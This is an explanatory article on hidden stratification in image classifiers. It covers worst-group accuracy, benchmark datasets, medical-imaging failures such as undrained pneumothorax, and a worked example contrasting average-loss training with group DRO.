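# Hidden stratification in image classifiers: how unlabelled subclasses fail, and what clustering and worst-group training can do about it

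## Classes, unlabelled subclasses and worst-case accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant" for photographs of skin lesions. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly. Accuracy can fail to reveal hidden stratification, in which the classifier does well on a class as a whole but badly on one distinct kind of image within it. The problem arises when a single label covers kinds of image that look different, such as scans of solid and subsolid tumours that are both labelled "lung cancer".

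A superclass is a coarse class named by the labels, and a hidden subclass is a distinct kind of image within it that the labels do not mark. In *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) give the example of "dog" as a superclass, with Labradors and Chihuahuas as subclasses. Most people can easily tell a cat from a dog, but naming the breed takes time and specialist knowledge, so the finer labels cost more. Sometimes nobody knows in advance which subclasses exist. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe a dermatology dataset that had more than 2,000 diagnostic categories but still left out important visual differences, such as the presence of skin markers in the picture.

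The term "hidden stratification" comes from genetics, where it describes unrecognised variation within a population that complicates genomic analysis. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, brought it to medical imaging with Jared Dunnmon, Gustavo Carneiro and Christopher Ré in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a 2019 preprint that they presented at a conference in April 2020. They used the term for a property of the data, the presence of unrecognised subsets that may affect training, measured performance and patients. They did not present the observation as new, and noted that epidemiologists already knew similar problems as "spectrum effects". Later work mostly uses the term for the result, a large difference in a classifier's performance between the subclasses of one superclass. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni,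 Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022, first appeared in 2020) defines it this way.

### Training, validation and testing

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in the pixels of an image and computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions on a set of labelled images.

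To measure improvement, developers use a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. Accuracy would be a poor guide during training, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every prediction as it was, while the loss responds to each small change. For a classifier *f* and *n* training images *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the training loss is the mean

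R(*f*) = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single image. Ordinary training minimises this mean. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and "average-loss training" describes the same thing.

A network with enough parameters can fit its training images almost perfectly and still make mistakes on new ones, so developers split their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, and the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and to pick the best saved version of the network. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished classifier will do on images it has never seen. The split matters for hidden stratification because a rare subclass has few images in each set. If a subclass makes up 1% of a collection and the test set holds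 1,000 images, developers have only about ten images for estimating the classifier's accuracy on that subclass.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold chosen for raising an alarm. A skin-lesion classifier gives each image a malignancy score and flags the image if the score is high enough. With a lower threshold, it detects more cancers but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Researchers calculate the AUROC of a benign subclass by comparing only that subclass's images with all the malignant ones.

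### How a failure disappears in an average

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images of one class. Of these, 950 belong to a common subclass, on which the classifier is 98% accurate, and 50 belong to a rare subclass, on which it is 40% accurate. The classifier gets 931 of the common images and 20 of the rare ones right, for an overall accuracy of 95.1%. This overall accuracy is high, but 30 of the 49 errors are in the rare subclass, which makes up only 5% of the images. A classifier that was 95.1% accurate on both subclasses would have the same overall accuracy.

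The average is also a poor guide to whether a classifier has improved. If retraining raised accuracy on the rare subclass from 40% to 80% and lowered it on the common one from 98% to 96%, overall accuracy would rise only from 95.1% to 95.2%. AUROC can also hide differences between subclasses. If half of the benign images have an AUROC of 0.99 against the malignant ones and the other half 0.91, the overall AUROC is 0.95.

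How much this matters depends on what the rare subclass is. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and an AI system that each detect 95% of cancers, where 5% of the cancers belong to an aggressive subtype that shortens life drastically if treated late. The doctor has learned to watch for that subtype and mostly misses slow-growing tumours. The system has learned "cancer" as a single category from examples of which only one in twenty shows the subtype, and the cancers it misses are of that subtype. Both have the same sensitivity, the share of true cases detected, but the consequences for patients are very different. The numbers are invented, but guidance on testing addresses the same concern. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, since measures over the whole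 test set do not show whether any subset underperforms.

### Notation for worst-case accuracy

Sohoni and colleagues give the problem a compact form. Each image *x* has a superclass label *y*, which the developers see, and a subclass label *z*, which they do not. Every subclass belongs to exactly one superclass, so *z* determines *y*: anyone who knew that an animal was a Labrador would know that it was a dog. The reverse does not hold. The usual aim is a classifier with high average accuracy,

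average accuracy = P(*f*(*x*) = *y*),

the probability that the prediction for a randomly drawn image matches its superclass. The alternative is to aim for high worst-case subclass accuracy,

worst-case subclass accuracy = min over *c* of P(*f*(*x*) = *y* | *z* = *c*),

where the vertical bar means "given". To compute it, one takes the images of each subclass *c* in turn, finds the share that the classifier assigns to the right superclass, and keeps the lowest value. The classifier never has to name the subclass; it gets a Labrador right by answering "dog". In the invented example the average accuracy is 95.1% and the worst-case accuracy is 40%. Papers also write "robust accuracy" or "worst-group accuracy" for this minimum, and it remains a standard measure: *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports it alongside average accuracy on its benchmarks, with AUROC for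 skin lesions.

Low worst-case accuracy is not enough to show hidden stratification. A classifier that is 60% accurate on every subclass has poor worst-case accuracy but no hidden stratification, and its average accuracy, also 60%, reveals the weakness.

The average accuracy is the sum of the subclass accuracies, each multiplied by the subclass's share of the images. It can be estimated without knowing *z*, by counting correct predictions on images with superclass labels. The minimum can't be computed from the same data, because the images must first be sorted by subclass. The average doesn't narrow down the minimum much either. If we know only that a class has 95.1% accuracy and that some subclass makes up 5% of it, the accuracy on that subclass could be anything from 2% to 100%.

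A classifier's errors alone are not enough to identify subclasses. If any set of images could count as a subclass, the misclassified images would form one with zero accuracy, and every imperfect classifier would have a worst-case accuracy of zero. Sohoni and colleagues therefore assume that subclasses are meaningful groups with some structure of their own, rather than arbitrary sets. A method without subclass labels has to find that structure another way.

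The missing *z* affects training and validation as well as testing. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group in a given list, needs to know the group of every training image. Choosing settings by worst-case accuracy requires the same information for the validation set. Records kept for other purposes, such as a patient's age or the make of a scanner, may not supply it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that in medical imaging, the failures that matter clinically do not always match the available records.

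Other work uses different names for the same two-level structure. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) calls subclasses "subtypes" and classes "supertypes", and studies subtypes that are absent from the training data. Hidden stratification usually concerns subclasses whose images are in the training set but lack subclass labels.

### Class imbalance and spurious correlation

Class imbalance means that the labelled classes differ in size. Developers can detect it by counting labels and correct it by giving the smaller class more weight or discarding images from the larger one. Neither correction changes the proportions of subclasses within a class. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) distinguish balance between classes from balance within them, and show that fixing one can worsen the other. In the Waterbirds benchmark,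 the training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and only 184 of the landbirds appear over water. Discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal would leave about 56 of those 184. Hill and colleagues found that this balancing harmed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Backgrounds are the standard example. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, notes that a classifier that recognizes a car on a road may miss the same car pasted onto clouds. Li took objects from photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds, and searched for the pairing of objects with backgrounds that was hardest for one set of classifiers. On new photographs, 14 classifiers not used in the search averaged 43.7% accuracy with that pairing and 50.3% with random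 pairings.

When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the images that lack it, or that show the feature typical of another class, become a failing subclass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this in chest X-rays, where a model was worse at recognising collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. They list spurious correlation as one of four traits of failing subclasses, along with rarity, inaccurate labels within the subclass, and subtle visual signs. A rare subclass can fail with no misleading background or device in the picture, so a method that looks only for spurious features could miss it.

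### Four datasets

Much of the evidence on hidden stratification comes from a few image datasets with known subclass labels. Researchers can withhold those labels from a method and then use them to evaluate it. Sohoni and colleagues used four such datasets. Two of them, Waterbirds and the hair-colour task on CelebA, follow the set-up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

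| Dataset | Superclasses | Hidden subclasses | Training images | Subclass of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, waterbird | land or water background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land: 56 images |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | male or female | 162,770 | blond men: 1,387 images, about 6% of blond faces |
| U-MNIST | digits 0–4, digits 5–9 | the ten digits | 48,000 before the removal of 95% of the 8s | 8s: 1.2% of their superclass |
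| ISIC | benign, malignant | benign with or without a coloured patch | 80% of the images marked benign or malignant in an archive of 23,906 | benign without a patch, especially if diagnosis took a biopsy |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto images of forests, lakes and oceans, so that 95% of the training birds in each class appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, they divided each class equally between land and water to provide enough images of the rare combinations to measure. They calculate average accuracy by weighting the four combinations by their shares of the training set. They warn that the balanced validation set makes the benchmark easier than practice, where the validation images would usually be as skewed as the training images and the choice of settings would be noisier. Waterbirds also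 contains some wrong labels, which Hill and colleagues leave uncorrected to match earlier work.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, each annotated with 40 attributes. Hair colour is the superclass, and the gender annotation defines the subclasses. The standard test set has only 180 blond men, according to Hill and colleagues. If a classifier gets about 40% of them right, sampling error alone makes that accuracy estimate uncertain by roughly seven percentage points in either direction.

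U-MNIST (undersampled MNIST) is a version of the MNIST handwritten digit dataset with very few 8s in the training set. The 8s have no misleading background, so the dataset isolates the effect of rarity. Sohoni and colleagues kept all the 8s in the validation and test sets, because undersampling them there too would have left only 50 to 60. They then gave the 8s less weight when computing averages.

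ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, is the only medical collection of the four. About half of its benign images show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion, which makes them easy to classify. The text of *No Subclass Left Behind* gives 48% as the share of benign images with a patch, but a table in the paper gives 48% as the share without one. The paper's other figures fit the table better, because 49% of the patch-free images needed a biopsy and those biopsied images make up 23% of the benign training images, close to 49% of 48%. Results on ISIC use AUROC because malignant images are much scarcer than benign ones. After ordinary training, the classifier gets every benign image right at the default threshold and many malignant ones wrong, so accuracy would be the same for all the benign subclasses.

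## Which subclasses fail in real image collections

Much of the early evidence comes from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. In 2019 and 2020, they compared subclasses in one benchmark of everyday photographs and three collections of x-rays to test whether their four suspected traits of failing subclasses lower performance. For some collections they had finer labels than those used to train the classifier, and for one they found the subclasses by reviewing the classifier's errors.

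Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 photographs in 20 superclasses, each with five equally common subclasses. They trained it on the superclass labels alone, then measured how often it put the images of each subclass in the right superclass. In the worst cases, accuracy on a subclass was more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on its superclass.

The accuracies of the five subclasses in a superclass would differ somewhat by chance even if the network did equally well on every kind of image. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the subclass labels within each superclass and recalculated the variance between subclasses. It was 66% lower on average, so chance could explain only about a third of the original variance. Rarity could not explain the rest, because every subclass had the same number of images.

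### Rarity

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the effect of rarity directly by removing 75% of the dolphins from the training set and retraining the network. Accuracy on dolphins fell 14 points, from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on their superclass, marine mammals, fell only 4, from 69% to 65%. Dolphins are a fifth of that superclass, so their own decline accounts for about three of the four points. In the same experiment with mountains, accuracy fell 19 points on the subclass and 5 on its superclass.

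The researchers also examined a network that detected hip fractures on pelvic x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUROC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 0.981 over all 643 fractures, but 0.911 for the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Subtrochanteric fractures, lower down the bone, were rarer, with 29 cases, but the network detected them more often than cervical fractures, with a sensitivity of 0.957.

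The difference for cervical fractures also depended on the threshold. It was statistically significant at the threshold chosen for use, but the AUROCs of the subclasses did not differ significantly from the overall AUROC. At a much lower threshold, which would falsely flag half of the healthy hips, the network detected nearly all the cervical fractures. The fractures it missed at the chosen threshold had scored higher than many healthy hips.

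Rarity was an even poorer predictor of failure in MURA, a collection of limb x-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" in their routine work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall. Of the three abnormal subclasses they studied, it was 0.98 for the rarest, metalwork such as surgical implants, and 0.76 for the most common, degenerative joint disease.

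| Abnormal subclass in MURA | Share of abnormal cases | Share of its cases with the label "abnormal" | Sensitivity when half of normal images raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metalwork | 11% | 85% | 1.00 |
| Fracture | 30% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 60% | 0.80 |

The network detected metalwork more reliably than fractures, even though the metalwork labels were less accurate, probably because metal is easy to see. Metal is denser than anything else on an x-ray, so it appears as a bright, sharply bounded shape, and a network may need few examples to learn it.

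Rare anatomy remained a problem for more recent systems. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Ten of the models averaged 73% accuracy on the typical images and 34% on the rare ones. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%, so people also found the rare images somewhat harder, but the models' drop was almost five times as large. The result is evidence about rarity in general more than about hidden stratification, because these models were not classifiers trained on coarse labels.

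### Poor label quality

Label errors can concentrate in one subclass, as they do in MURA. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", so a network trained on them was given many diseased joints as examples of normal ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave out findings that make no difference to the patient, so labels taken from clinical practice will be least accurate for minor conditions. For the same reason, they thought the weak result for degenerative disease was unlikely to matter clinically.

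Degenerative disease is also hard to see, so the failure on MURA could come from bad labels, subtle signs, or both. In a cleaner test on CIFAR-100, the researchers gave 25% of the images in one subclass a random wrong superclass and left the other labels alone. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, nearly as far as when three quarters of the mountains were missing, while accuracy on their superclass fell from 87% to 82%. Accuracy fell 5 points on dolphins and 2 points on their superclass, marine mammals. The dolphin result is weak evidence by itself because, if the researchers used the standard held-out set with 100 images of each subclass, 5 points are five images.

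Neither experiment tested what happens when the mistakes also affect the validation set. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this with mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Radiologists grade breast tissue from A, mostly fatty, to D, mostly dense, and the researchers trained networks to separate A and B ("not dense") from C and D ("dense"). They treated the existing labels as correct, then picked one group of images and changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of its category C patients, because a radiologist might plausibly misjudge these borderline cases.

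The researchers grouped the images by the maker of the mammography machine. Hologic machines produced 89.0% of the images, GE machines 8.3% and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. The dense images from one maker form a hidden subclass of the "dense" superclass. A network could learn to identify the maker from the image with an AUROC of 1.00, so the makers were fully separable. For comparison, the researchers divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart.

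For each trained network, they set the threshold so that 10% of the non-dense validation images would raise a false alarm. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels containing the same kind of errors as the training set. The table gives the share of dense test images that the networks identified, judged by the correct labels.

| Maker whose images had wrong labels | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
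|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| Fujifilm | with errors | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Hologic | correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic | with errors | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

When the wrong labels were on Fujifilm images, nearly all the harm to performance was on Fujifilm images. The network could distinguish these images from the others, so training on the wrong labels changed its features mainly for them, and the features of dense Fujifilm images became more like those of non-dense ones. The threshold hardly changed because it depended mostly on the far more numerous Hologic images, so many dense Fujifilm images fell below it. The false alarm rate on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. This suggests that the network was giving Fujifilm images lower scores in general, and that a separate threshold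 for them might recover some of the lost sensitivity.

Errors in the Hologic training labels did little harm as long as the validation labels were correct, because the threshold dropped along with the scores of dense images. When the validation labels had errors too, sensitivity on Hologic images fell to 0.518. Many dense validation images were then labelled "not dense", so flagging them counted as a false alarm, and keeping false alarms to 10% required a much higher threshold.

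When the validation labels contained errors, sensitivity fell equally in all three random groups, from about 0.91 to 0.83. Mislabelling one group therefore made sensitivity differ between groups only when the network could tell the groups apart. Stanley and colleagues tested only one error rate, errors in one direction, and groups defined by equipment, so groups of patients may behave differently.

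### Subtle appearance

In the Adelaide hip data, sensitivity was lowest, at 0.900, for the 38 fractures that a radiologist had described as subtle. It was 0.983 for mildly displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have shifted slightly, and at least 0.996 for moderately and severely displaced ones. The estimate for subtle fractures is rough because it reflects only about four missed cases, although its difference from the overall sensitivity was statistically significant.

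Commercial hip-fracture software now does well on similar cases. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, ran BoneView on x-rays of 197 patients whose thigh bone had broken at the neck without shifting. The software flagged 189 of the fractures, marked six as doubtful and missed two. The hospital's radiologists had reported 160, marked 22 as doubtful and missed 15. The study left out displaced fractures, so it could not measure how much better the software does on them. The difference could be at most about four percentage points, because the software flagged 96% of the non-displaced fractures, which are harder to detect.

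That study used cases from one hospital, chosen so that half of the x-rays showed a fracture. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026) instead followed 539 consecutive patients at two Danish emergency departments that used a different product, Milvue SmartUrgences. Its sensitivity was 96.9% for femoral neck fractures and 97.8% for intertrochanteric fractures, which lie just below. These figures exclude 52 patients for whom the software gave a doubtful answer, two of whom had fractures. The weakness at the femoral neck seen in the Adelaide data was almost absent.

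Fractures that barely show on an x-ray were even harder for the software to detect. Some patients in the Danish study had an MRI or CT scan after their x-ray. On the original x-rays, the software had flagged three of the five fractures that MRI revealed and four of the six that CT revealed. These numbers are very small, but reporting sensitivity by fracture location would not show this difference.

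Mammography provides larger samples. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell suspicious patches of a mammogram from normal ones and tested it on 13,390 patches. It detected 92.7% of the suspicious patches overall, including 94.9% of those with masses and 93.9% of those with calcifications, but only 81.0% of those with architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern without an obvious mass. Detection rates varied much less between patient groups, from 91.8% to 93.8% across racial groups and from 92.2% to 93.2% across age groups. Architectural distortion was also the rarest finding, with 579 test patches against 1,776 for masses, which may partly explain its lower detection rate.

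A commercial product showed a similar pattern. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) evaluated software from Lunit, which contributed to the study, on 163,449 screening exams with three-dimensional mammography. Performance was similar across demographic groups but significantly lower for non-invasive cancers (AUROC 0.85), cases with calcifications (0.80) and dense breasts (0.90). Calcifications were not a problem in Woo and colleagues' study, so a subclass that is hard for one system may be easy for another. In both studies, an evaluation by age and race alone would have missed the largest gaps.

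### Spurious features

The best-known case of hidden stratification concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an x-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays. While reviewing its errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. When the network flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't.

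The undrained cases matter more because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so they are at little further risk from it. A hospital would use such software mainly to find undiagnosed cases, and the network did much worse on those than its overall AUROC suggested. The test images reflected the patients the hospital had treated, so a larger test set from the same source would have had the same problem.

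The drain may not explain the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this widened it. The undrained cases were also a minority of the positive images. These x-rays combine three of the four traits, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some newer networks still have this problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six models trained on medical images and text recognised pneumothorax with and without drains. Five did better with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and sensitivity that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at recognising pneumothorax in another collection (AUROC 0.45), so its lack of an advantage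 with drains is not a sign of robustness.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* when they trained a simple classifier on the features of one of those six models. The AUROC on CXR-14 was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The drain labels are unreliable, though. People labelled the images with pneumothorax, but another network labelled the rest. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

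Oakden-Rayner and colleagues stated in their 2020 study that 80% of the pneumothoraces in their test set had drains, but the true share may have been lower. If they compared both subclasses with the same negative images, a share of 80% would give an overall AUROC of about 0.91. They reported 0.87, which fits a share of about 60% better. Pedersen and colleagues counted drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the collection's official test set, though the two studies may have used different test images. The gap between the subclass AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't depend on the share.

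### A pneumothorax network without the gap

The drain gap is not inevitable. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested commercial software trained to detect 124 findings on chest x-rays, including drains. Annalise.ai, which sells the software, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were seconded to it. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no interests.

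Three thoracic radiologists labelled the test set of 2,557 x-ray studies, which contained 166 cases of simple pneumothorax and 49 of tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the organs in the middle of the chest to one side. The researchers tested whether the AUROC in each of four subgroups was non-inferior to the AUROC in the whole test set, meaning that the data ruled out a drop of more than 0.05. The subgroups were patients without a drain, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright for the x-ray.

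The software passed in all four subgroups for both forms of pneumothorax. For simple pneumothorax, its AUROC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. In the 2020 study, the AUROC for cases without a drain was 0.10 below the overall figure. That is twice the margin Seah and colleagues allowed, so their test would almost certainly have detected a gap that large. The confidence interval for patients without a drain excluded any drop larger than 0.002.

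The evidence is weaker for other groups. Only 19 of the tension pneumothoraces were in patients who were not upright, and the researchers say the study may have been too small to detect subtle differences. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, so the result may not hold at other hospitals. Since the researchers chose the four subgroups in advance, the software could still fail on a kind of image they did not check.

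Seah and colleagues attribute the result to the breadth of the labels, arguing that a network trained to report drains as a separate finding is less likely to confuse them with pneumothorax. As circumstantial support, they note that the largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without its own label among the 124 findings. But pneumothorax is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The study didn't compare the network with an otherwise identical one trained on fewer labels, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the software's high overall accuracy.

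### Failing groups without a recorded category

All of these studies measured subclasses that someone had already named. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for unnamed ones in a collection of 223,228 chest x-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart and clustered the test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on records such as age, sex, race and x-ray view. Sensitivity varied much more, from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the recorded groups.

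Part of this difference comes from how the clusters were made. Bissoto and colleagues clustered the images by their visual features and the network's predictions, so images the network had flagged tended to end up together. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network flagged almost everything, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity (the share of negative images left unflagged) of 0.02. The same caution applies to an earlier paper from this line of work, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which reported a group of 738 skin-lesion images with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of those images were positive, so nearly all the errors were false alarms.

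Another cluster, which is harder to dismiss, contained a high proportion of men and of patients with a high body mass index. The network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, give or take ten points. It detected 48% among men in general and 47% among patients with morbid obesity, so checking sex or obesity alone would not have revealed the problem. In a further cluster it detected 22%, and the researchers found nothing in the records strongly associated with that cluster.

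## How training on average loss neglects a rare subclass

Average-loss training gives every image the same weight, so a subclass influences the network in proportion to its size. If π_c is the share of training images in subclass *c*, and R_c(*f*) is the classifier's mean loss on those images, the training loss is

R(*f*) = π₁R₁(*f*) + π₂R₂(*f*) + … + π_C R_C(*f*),

where *C* is the number of subclasses. Networks train by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is a sum of the directions for the separate subclasses, with the same weights π_c. If a rare subclass makes up 5% of the images, a change that lowers its mean loss by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the mean loss on the other images by less than 5/95, or about 0.05.

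A second factor, the shape of the loss, helps the rare subclass. With two classes, the usual loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* is the classifier's score in favour of the correct class and is negative when the prediction is wrong. The slope of this loss has size σ(−*m*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function. The slope is close to 1 for a badly misclassified image and close to 0 for one classified correctly with confidence. As the classifier becomes confident on the common images, each of them therefore influences training less, while the misclassified rare images keep their influence.

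This correction can be very slow. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a majority part and a minority part, and proved that when the minority part is small enough, each minimum of the full loss lies close to a minimum of the majority part. They then trained a network on the majority group in a two-class photograph collection, added the minority group, about 3% of the images, and continued training. The parameters had to move by only 0.6% of their overall size to reach the new minimum, but the gradients near the majority-only solution were tiny, and the move took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the training set.

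### A two-dimensional example

Sohoni and colleagues use a generative model, which produces random data, to show how hidden subclasses lead to failures. The model first randomly draws several attributes, each −1 or +1, such as the type of bird and the type of background. Each combination of values is a subclass. The attributes and some Gaussian (bell-curve) noise determine a list of numerical features, which a fixed function turns into an image. The label depends on only some of the attributes, and the others create the hidden subclasses.

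The example has two attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, and the label is Z₂. The first feature is 4Z₁ plus noise, and the second is Z₁ + 3Z₂ plus noise. A share α of each class belongs to its rare subclass.

| Class | Subclass | Centre | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | common | (4, 4) | 1 − α |
| +1 | rare | (−4, 2) | α |
| −1 | common | (−4, −4) | 1 − α |
| −1 | rare | (4, −2) | α |

The standard deviation of the noise is also α, so the subclasses become tighter as the rare ones become rarer. The second feature is enough to tell the classes apart, since its centre is positive in one class and negative in the other. The first feature is spurious because it has the same sign as the label in the common subclasses but the opposite sign in the rare ones.

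The classifier is logistic regression, which computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Its decision boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to the weight vector *w* = (w₁, w₂). Sohoni and colleagues limit the norm (length) of *w* to a constant *R*. Because the two classes mirror each other, we need only consider class +1, where the margin is 4w₁ + 4w₂ at the centre of the common subclass and −4w₁ + 2w₂ at the centre of the rare one.

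When α is tiny, nearly all the loss comes from the common subclass. For a weight vector of fixed length, that loss is lowest when the vector points at (4, 4), so average-loss training tends to the direction (1, 1). The common centre is then 5.66 units from the boundary on the correct side, and the rare centre is 1.41 units away on the wrong side. Sohoni and colleagues prove that worst-case accuracy falls towards zero at least as fast as α does.

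Group DRO minimises the larger of the two subclass losses, so it makes the margins equal. Setting 4w₁ + 4w₂ = −4w₁ + 2w₂ gives w₂ = −4w₁, which is the direction (−1, 4). Both centres are then 12/√17, or 2.91 units, from the boundary on the correct side, and the worst-case accuracy tends to 1. (The paper divides this vector by √5 to give it length 1, but its length is √17. The misprint doesn't affect the boundary.)

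A linear classifier can therefore get both subclasses right, but training on average loss doesn't produce one that does. If the classifier used only the second feature, the centre of the common subclass would be 4 units from the boundary. Using the spurious feature as well increases this distance to 5.66, and in the average loss, that gain on nearly all the images outweighs the errors on a few.

### The limit on the weights

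This happens only if the subclass is rare enough, and the threshold depends on *R*. The paper does not give the threshold, so the calculation here is new. It simplifies the example by treating each subclass as a single point at its centre.

Take a weight vector of length *R* in the direction (1, 2), which puts the rare centre exactly on the boundary. Turning the vector slightly further from (1, 1) moves the rare centre to the correct side. Per radian of turning, the rare margin rises by 10R/√5 and the common margin falls by 4R/√5. The loss has a slope of σ(0) = ½ at the rare centre and σ(−12R/√5), or about σ(−5.37R), at the common one. The turn raises the average loss if

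(1 − α) × 4 × σ(−5.37R) > α × 10 × ½,

which simplifies to

α/(1 − α) < 0.8 × σ(−5.37R).

When this inequality holds, the best weight vector lies on the (1, 1) side of (1, 2), and the classifier misclassifies the rare subclass.

| Limit *R* on the norm | Highest probability the classifier can give the correct class at the common centre | Rare share below which it gets the rare subclass wrong |
|---|---|---|
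| 0.1 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.37% |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.0017% |

With a tight limit, the classifier cannot be confident about the common images, so they keep most of their influence and a subclass with a fifth of the images can be neglected. With a looser limit, the common images soon have almost no influence. At *R* = 1 and direction (1, 2), the slope at the rare centre is about 108 times the slope at the common centre.

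Without a limit on the size of the weights, the loss keeps falling as they grow. However small α is, their direction approaches (−1, 4), the group DRO solution, which puts the nearest centre as far as possible from the boundary. The result in this version of the example therefore depends on the limit, although Sohoni and colleagues say that the limit is unnecessary and only simplifies their proof.

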